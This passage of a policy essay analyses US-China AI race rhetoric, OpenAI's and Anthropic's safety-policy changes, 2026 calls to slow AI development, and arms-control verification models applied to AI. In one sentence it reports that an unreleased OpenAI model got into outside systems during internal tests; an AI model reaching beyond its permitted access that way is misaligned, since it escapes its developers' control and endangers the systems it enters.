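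Liu and Widder argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the new data centres and controls as proof of the race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which American measures against Chinese AI lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

These accounts fit the events, but so does the simpler explanation that a government worried about Chinese military power might have restricted the chips even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Comparing texts can show how officials justified a policy, but not what they would have done without that justification.

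The White House published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, while the World AI Conference was meeting in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference complained about the plan's opening line, which said the United States was racing for "global dominance". The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted, although the evidence here is one person's account of other people's difficulties.

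Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would still make the same skills obsolete, so there was no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Liu also distrusted OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. The post shows that someone building Chinese models expects rivals to keep going and acts on that expectation. But Liu was reacting to what American companies build and how they might use it, and might have felt the same if American politicians had said nothing.

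A controlled experiment could separate the effect of race rhetoric from the effect of the facts about Chinese AI. Researchers could give similar officials the same facts, describe the situation as a race to half of them and as ordinary competition to the other half, and ask both groups how much safety testing to require. None of these studies of rhetoric did this. Even a clear result would only show what officials say in a survey, and they might decide differently when lobbyists, budgets and colleagues are involved.

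### Is the race a pretext?

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces who promoted the story of an AI race and why. An article in Transformer by one of the four covers much of the same history, which begins in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

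Other companies have cited competition with China when arguing against regulation or for more military spending. In 2018, at a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

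The strongest sign that companies use the race as a pretext is that they cite it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States will win by keeping advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says the country will win by selling American technology to the world. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Still, people can sincerely disagree about how to win, and a company may believe an argument that profits it. Transformer accepts that some advocates have real concerns.

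Politicians seem to have picked up some of this language from industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorted statements from the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI by theme. Industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development with American values, and several senators then did the same. That order suggests the witnesses influenced the senators, but senators often invite witnesses who already share their views.

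Abiri tests the argument itself rather than the motives behind it, and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that giving up safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation seriously slows companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri disputes all three. On the second, Abiri points to companies that say clear rules help them plan, and to research showing that environmental regulation has often cost firms less than they feared. AI developers face different rules from carmakers, though, and a law that delays a new AI model by three months could matter a lot to a company with a lead of the same length.

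The race argument has influenced policy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on safety reporting soon after taking office, then told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. Six months later the White House released a plan for removing barriers to innovation, titled "Winning the Race". Trump's supporters had other reasons to want less regulation, however, and the race argument doesn't always prevail. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned of defeat by China, but it never became law. California later passed a transparency law for advanced AI, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with that law and with European rules.

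### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Company safety policies are better evidence about corner-cutting than speeches are, because they set out in advance what a company will do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

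The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 30 points, and the first two have a clause like OpenAI's. Both could drop to just above 30. They couldn't push each other lower, because each must stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. So the clause can't start a downward spiral between two companies that follow it, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone else.

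The requirement to confirm that the risks have changed should make a mistaken response less likely, much as forgiveness does in the repeated game. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions hold, and any single company can easily meet the third. Six companies could each judge correctly that loosening a safeguard adds almost nothing to the total risk, yet together raise it considerably.

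OpenAI had little to lose by including the clause in its 2025 framework, which said that the company's most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The decision to keep or drop the clause will be more informative than the original decision to include it, because using the clause could now do serious harm.

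### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise (Anthropic, 2026).

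The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

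This is how a player in an assurance game reasons. The policy says "this situation has not yet arisen", referring to a lone developer pausing while others race ahead. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise based on what it expected its rivals to do. Clear evidence that they would also pause might have changed the decision, but none of them had made a promise that Anthropic could rely on.

By dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic removed a barrier to cutting corners on safety later, but it hasn't yet cut them. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic also added regular public reports on risk and promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. That promise could raise safety standards, whereas OpenAI's clause allows them to fall.

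The policy also includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. That confidence is harder to reach as the number of developers grows. If one careless company is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying, then with two companies, each can be 90% confident that its only rival will comply. With five, the chance that all four rivals comply is 66%, just under the 2/3 trust threshold in the earlier example, and with twelve it is 31%. A law that applies to every company would help by making their choices depend on the same enforcement, and Anthropic says in its policy that outside bodies overseeing all leading developers would probably be best.

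People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's safety promises.

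If those outsiders are right, the promise did too little to bind Anthropic, because the company could withstand the damage to its reputation. If Karnofsky is right, the promise was conditional from the start and people trusted it too much. Either way, a rival should now give less weight to a voluntary promise to pause, even if the company making it is sincere.

Neither company's text names China as the competitor that would justify loosening safeguards. They refer to other developers, and most of the leading ones are American. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) summarises the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that the US-China rivalry largely explains the race between American companies, so those companies can't be controlled without a US-China agreement. The safety policies complicate this argument because they suggest a less direct connection. Fear of China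 has helped to keep federal rules weak, and weak rules leave each company to worry about the others. If so, Congress could reduce some of the pressure on these companies by passing a law that binds every American developer, before Beijing agrees to anything.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

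The companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked both below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Releasing new models while calling for a slowdown is only weak evidence of hypocrisy, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would probably also keep releasing models until the others agreed. Suppose 95% of sincere companies and 99% of insincere ones would do so. An observer who thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that only to 49% after seeing a new release. The releases show that none of the companies was willing to slow down first.

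AI executives' public support for a slowdown is also weak evidence of what they will do. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which analyses the language of AI executives, found that 18 of the 19 it studied hadn't signed a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The study treats this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety movement. But signing wouldn't have proved that they agreed with it, since Musk signed in March 2023 and had announced a new AI company, xAI, by July.

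Amodei's November proposal is more specific, so we can ask what Anthropic would give up under it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks has opposed such rules before. When DeepSeek released R1, he said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's safety order. His charge still deserves an answer, because a large company may gain from a rule that hurts its smaller competitors more, in which case supporting the rule would not be a costly signal.

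| Amodei's proposal | Who would probably bear most of the burden |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Smaller developers, for whom a fixed expense is a larger share of revenue |
| Evaluators working inside laboratories | All leading developers, including Anthropic |
| Government power to block risky training | Developers of the most powerful systems |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Whichever developer reaches that point first |

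The charge fits the first proposal best. The last is a smaller sacrifice for a leading company than it looks. If every American developer has to wait when it reaches the same point, the leader keeps its lead over the others. It loses time only to developers the law doesn't cover, such as those in China. Amodei also opposes a general pause, which would be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic.

OpenAI came closer to a costly act in August. According to eWeek, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. Delaying such a run is expensive. But OpenAI acted after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal tests, and a company with no interest in reassuring its rivals might also pause to fix such a problem. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI takes accidents seriously than that it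 would let rivals gain on it.

Political spending could reveal more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future in August 2025. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund's donors spent a great deal to promote the industry, while Altman's support for a slowdown cost nothing. His words would be easier to believe if the fund supported candidates who favour mandatory testing, or if OpenAI lobbied for a bill that would delay its own next model. A company could also hold back a finished model while its rivals released theirs, and let outsiders confirm that the model was ready.

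Chinese readers of Amodei's call for a slowdown also have to consider that he has argued for tighter chip controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that democracies build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. A 60-to-90-day wait for American companies alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and a government bent on dominance would be reluctant to give them that time. But tighter chip controls could offset the gain, so a Chinese government that saw both policies together would have little reason to slow down.

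## Whether mixed signals help or block verification agreements

Even if Beijing and Washington both wanted to slow down, each would need to verify that the other was doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

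### How much inspectors need to see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another state watches it. A deal works only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

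If S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%, monitoring has to catch 44% of attempts. If λ rises to 12%, it has to catch 57%. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept closer monitoring.

Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify an agreement. When they aren't, the state being inspected has to admit the other side's inspectors, and what they learn must not help the other side so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

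Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France had learned this, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Khrushchev later had the same fear of exposing a weakness, and a government that has exaggerated its progress in AI would also have this reason to refuse inspectors.

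AI is more like aircraft than battleships because, although a large data centre is hard to hide, its owner can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a more powerful model the next.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspectors. Some objections to inspection may have been excuses, since a government that planned to cheat would also complain about spies. The British papers are fairly good evidence because officials wrote them for one another, not for France or the public.

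### How hostility makes inspection more dangerous

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to American efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

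Washington's hostility had made inspections more dangerous for Saddam, so he obstructed them. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, which made Washington more hostile.

Signals can't have this effect in Coe and Vaynman's model, because each side already knows the other's payoffs. Suppose instead that the inspected state is unsure whether the other side will misuse what it learns from inspections. If the inspected state gains 10 from the deal and would lose 40 from misuse, it will admit inspectors only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 25%. A hostile signal that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% ends the deal, even though the inspectors haven't asked to see anything new.

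Safer procedures can offset such a signal. If inspectors learned half as much unnecessary information, the harm from misuse would be 20, and the state would accept a risk of up to 50%. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty used a similar safeguard, a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Iraq had to fear coup plots and air strikes as well as harsh speeches, so its case is evidence about hostile acts. A government might ignore harsh words that did not come with a record of such acts.

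### How inspection reduces the need for trust

In the assurance game described earlier, a government holds back only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. Inspectors can lower that threshold. Suppose they catch cheating early with probability v, so that the compliant government can start racing and get 2 instead of the 0 it gets from holding back alone. The trust threshold becomes

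(2 − 2v) / (3 − 2v).

| Chance of catching cheating early | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 17% |

With a 90% chance of early detection, a hostile speech that cuts confidence from 70% to 60% no longer starts a race. Inspectors also make the rival more likely to comply, because a cheater who is caught early gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

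Mixed signals probably do the most harm before inspections begin, when governments are deciding whom to let in. Once monitoring works, governments' rhetoric matters less. This fits the history of the Cold War missile limits, which survived years of hostile language.

### What inspectors would check in AI

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the checks in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause the most advanced AI development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train models only in audited clusters, and researchers would open their work to scrutiny.

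| What inspectors examine | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has | Shortages, and which sites to attack |
| Data centres | Whether a large training run may be under way | Layout, defences and customers' work |
| Training runs | How large a run is and what it is for | Training methods and data |
| Research | Whether developers can now do more with fewer chips | Discoveries the rival could copy |

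Chips are the easiest to check, because inspectors can count them without new technology. They don't need to examine every one. If 1% of a country's declared chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, however many chips there are. But sampling declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. Satellite images and electricity records can help find a large secret site, but they're less useful for finding many small ones.

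American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to declare their chips honestly. A company that has smuggled chips can't declare them without admitting how it got them. Washington might have to offer an amnesty to get a full count, while critics at home demanded tougher action against smugglers.

Training runs are harder to check than chips. An electricity meter shows that chips are busy but not what they're computing. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training and give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each, so that it couldn't alter them later. The inspectors would choose some stretches of training at random for the developer to repeat. If 5% of the stretches in the record were false, repeating 60 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. This would verify the runs the developer had recorded, but not a run on hidden chips.

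Inspectors wouldn't need to see the model if a sealed machine repeated the training and reported only whether the results matched. But each government would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the machine. Meters, seals and satellites already exist, but ways of checking a computation without exposing it are less mature. Gan leaves open how well AI inspections would work in practice. The AI company employees who signed July's open letter wanted Washington to back work on tools for pacing AI development, which suggests they thought the existing tools were inadequate.

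Building such tools with a rival also has risks. Engineers who design a detector together all learn what it misses. Explaining how to protect a server from tampering can show an attacker where to try. Training records may be the most sensitive, because they could help a rival catch up. In Gan's main example, 81% of the lagging country's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If inspections made that knowledge spread 10% faster, the laggard would catch up with a leader that had stopped about 0.6 months sooner, in a little over 11 months instead of 12. That loss is modest, but opening all research to scrutiny could leak much more.

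Governments could limit the leaks by testing their tools on old models and spare chips. They could also hire a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side is complying, although the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer at civilian-run sites that have no role in national security. Many AI data centres fit that description, but those that also serve armed forces or intelligence agencies do not. Moving secret work to separate buildings before any agreement would make the rest easier to inspect.

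### When refusing inspection replaces building weapons

A government may refuse even a safe inspection if uncertainty protects it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that may try to build some. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes, cost very little and reveal only whether the small power is armed.

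The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove never attacks, a hawk attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, and an opportunist attacks if it learns that the small power has none. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power loses its protection against opportunists, so it tries to build weapons. If the small power can refuse inspections, opportunists have to worry that it may be armed. It may then avoid the cost of building weapons, though it must sometimes build them or opportunists would stop worrying.

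An armed small power may refuse inspectors too, because it fears being attacked if it reveals its weapons. A few small powers might share weapons with terrorists, and other governments could mistake it for one of them.

To see who gains, suppose that half of all attempts to build weapons succeed and that 5% of small powers are dangerous. An attack costs the small power 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to 5, and it loses a further 6 if its target is armed. Leaving an ordinary armed power alone costs it 1, and leaving a dangerous one alone costs it 8. The paper's equations then give these results for an ordinary small power:

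| | Building costs 1.4 | Building costs 1.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it tries to build if its arms are always revealed | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that it tries to build if it keeps inspectors out | 65% | 27% |
| Chance of attack if its arms are always revealed | 27% | 27% |
| Chance of attack if it keeps inspectors out | 35% | 44% |
| Does the small power prefer secrecy? | Yes | No |
| Does the big power prefer secrecy? | Doves and hawks do; opportunists are divided | Yes, whatever its type |

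Secrecy reduces building whether building is cheaper or more expensive, but it also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. When building is cheaper, the small power still benefits overall because secrecy often saves it the expense of building and protects it from attack when it is unarmed. When building is more expensive, the big power gains most from the drop in building, while the small power suffers from the extra attacks.

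Tough talk can make the small power more likely to build. When building costs 1.4, there is an equilibrium in which the big power first sends either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspection, or a conciliatory one. About 16% of big powers, all of them opportunists, send the tough message because they want to know whether attacking is safe. The small power then always tries to build. After a conciliatory message, an ordinary small power tries to build only 55% of the time and keeps inspectors out. Hawks send the conciliatory message too, because they want an unarmed target. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the small power stops believing the message and this equilibrium no longer exists.

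### Does this apply to AI?

The argument assumes that weapons are a burden governments would like to avoid. But advanced AI can also make money, help cure diseases and write software, so a country may want to build it even if nobody threatens to attack. In the example, if the net cost of building falls below about 1.07, an ordinary small power always tries to build, with or without inspectors. Secrecy then does not discourage it from building, so the usual case for inspection is stronger.

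The United States and China also differ from the two countries in the model. Both already have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and either could be the one that wants to hide a weakness. The argument applies better to AI systems with no commercial use, such as a secret tool for disabling an enemy's air defences. A government might prefer to let rivals suspect it has such a tool rather than pay for one. The argument also applies better to a smaller state that can't afford the largest data centres but wants others to wonder what it has.

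Iraq is a test case for the two theories. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought his enemies would attack if they knew he had none. Coe and Vaynman reject the common version of this account, in which he was trying to deter Iran. They cite Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against it and none for it, and they argue that Saddam feared what inspectors would reveal about his own security.

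The two explanations call for different remedies. If a government fears that inspectors might see other secrets while they work, sealed machines and neutral inspectors can help. If its secret is that it has no weapon, no inspection procedure can help, because an accurate report would reveal that. It would need protection against attack before it could agree to inspection. A threat would make either kind of government less willing to agree.

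### Why the time to respond shrinks

An agreement can also weaken while both sides obey it. In Gan's model, two countries stop developing more capable AI but keep acquiring chips. If one secretly resumes development, the other has a response window in which to act before the secret programme overtakes it. When the pause begins, the lagging country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A year later, the capability gap is the same, but the lagging country's computing power has quadrupled, so it would catch up in 8.6 months.

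Gan combines this with a game in which each country pays for monitoring. The value of cooperating is C = 2.5, the value of cheating without a response is T = 3.2, and the value of a race is R = 1. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The programme then escapes notice throughout the window with probability exp(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

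C ≥ exp(−mw)T + [1 − exp(−mw)]R,

which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = 0.383/w.

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from avoiding a race, which is C − R, or 1.5. An amount m of monitoring costs 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible only while preventing cheating takes less monitoring than both countries will pay for. The two amounts are equal when the window is 6.89 months.

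| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could continue to month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't agree to a pause.

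These dates are illustrative. They depend heavily on the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. The game also assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario it comes from. With the scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart, so the threat wouldn't deter cheating. The window is also shorter between more equal rivals. A country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

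Gan's model leaves out speeches and doubts about the other side's motives, so it can't show what mixed signals do. It does show how much time would be lost if they caused delay. If both countries stop development but spend six months arguing over inspectors, only 12.9 of the 18.9 months are left when monitoring begins. Hesitation after an alarm loses more time per month of delay. If a government takes one month to restart its programme, perhaps because officials disagree about whether the rival is really cheating, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, the date moves to month 10.9.

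The effect of delay before any pause is harder to estimate, because both countries keep improving their systems and the gap between them may change. If the gap stayed the same, a larger stock of chips would shorten the window from the first day.

Distrust can also lead a government to demand too much certainty. The lowest level of monitoring that prevents cheating at the start of the pause would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough in the model, because a race is so much worse for the cheater than cooperation. But a government alarmed by hostile speeches might insist on better odds. Even a 50% chance would need 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country will accept. A 90% chance would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would accept.

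Gan's monitoring cost covers money and other resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Including those would make agreement harder. But Gan also finds that a verifiable promise by both countries to do equal safety research would make the pause more valuable and so extend cooperation to month 25.5.

### Winning approval at home

An American president who signs a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply, so they judge the deal partly by the president's reputation. A dove, who prefers to spend less on the military, might want to cut weapons even if the rival was going to cheat. A hawk wouldn't, so a hawk's signature is better evidence that the deal is safe.

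Suppose a senator thinks a proposed deal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a hawkish president would sign 80% of safe deals and 10% of unsafe ones, the signature raises the senator's confidence that the deal is safe to 89%. If a dovish president would sign 95% of safe deals and 70% of unsafe ones, the senator's confidence rises only to 58%. A senator who needs to be two-thirds sure would vote for the hawk's deal and against the dove's, even if the terms were identical.

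Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a dove can still get a treaty ratified but has to concede more. In their model, the president can win over a hawkish senator who knows the facts, usually by promising more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators know about the bargain, but they can still learn from the endorsement, because a well-informed hawk would demand more in return for supporting an unsafe treaty. Carter offered more defence spending to win votes for SALT II, and Barack Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win approval for New START.

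Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements that American presidents have signed with the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945:

| President's party | Signed | Approved | Most senators voting against an approved agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Democratic | 6 | 4 | 26 |

The difference in approval rates could easily be chance. If party made no difference, both failed agreements would be Democrats' about one time in seven. Two of the Republican agreements, signed in 1974 and 1976, also did not get a vote until 1990. The size of the opposition is better evidence, but presidents signed these agreements in different decades and on different terms. Kreps and colleagues therefore compare two pairs of similar agreements: SALT I with SALT II, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty with New START. In both pairs, the Republican president won approval easily, while the Democrat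 had to offer large concessions.

Survey experiments on public opinion support part of this argument. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks are in a better position at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy. However, the public may have little influence on a technical treaty. Kreps and colleagues cite a survey from December 2010, just before the vote on New START, in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

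Bargaining for votes can itself create a mixed signal. A president might win support for a limit on training AI models by promising more money for military AI or tighter controls on chips. The Soviet Union and Russia don't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered for votes, and both sides may have expected it. Chip controls would be harder to ignore, because they would restrict China directly. The model can't be used to predict how Beijing would respond, because the foreign government in the model doesn't react to a president's domestic bargains.

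Tough talk helps an agreement most when it comes from a leader with a long record of hawkish decisions. Senators have little reason to believe a dove who starts criticizing China a week before the vote. Tough talk also helps more when the undecided senators are hawks. But a leader who has promised to win the race risks losing support at home by accepting any limit.

The same reputation can cause trouble abroad, since a rival may suspect that a hawk's sudden offer is a trick. Suppose that tough talk raises the chance of Senate approval from 40% to 70% but lowers the chance that Beijing accepts the deal from 80% to 60%. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of an agreement rises from 32% to 42%. But it would fall below 32% if Beijing's chance of accepting dropped below about 46%. Strong verification makes such a drop less likely, because Beijing can then judge the offer by what its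 inspectors would see.

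## Mixed signals between the United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not limit AI development or create a way for either country to check what the other was doing. During the same months, Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its chip controls. Beijing called for safeguards while defending the copying and building up its own chip industry.

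### The Beijing summit and the dispute over copying

The year's first summit took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the plane afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails". MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further and reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails. Four months later, however, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that nobody had signed anything. Trump's "possibly" also suggests that he and Xi discussed guardrails without agreeing to them.

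Both governments acted like rivals that spring. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Washington had put sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces, and on refineries that bought Iranian oil. Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI.

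Each side had also made a concession. The United States had eased export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The concessions were more substantial than the talk of guardrails, but neither was a large sacrifice, because Nvidia earns money from selling H200s and China could reimpose its controls.

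Much of the dispute over copying concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

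Each side has a point. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Beijing's defence of its companies is weak evidence of its intentions, since almost any government would do the same.

According to Reuters, one US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and the United States would lose less by holding back alone than opponents of slowing down expect. That would lower Washington's trust threshold. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation is only one factor among several, in which case the effect would be smaller.

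### The Washington summit

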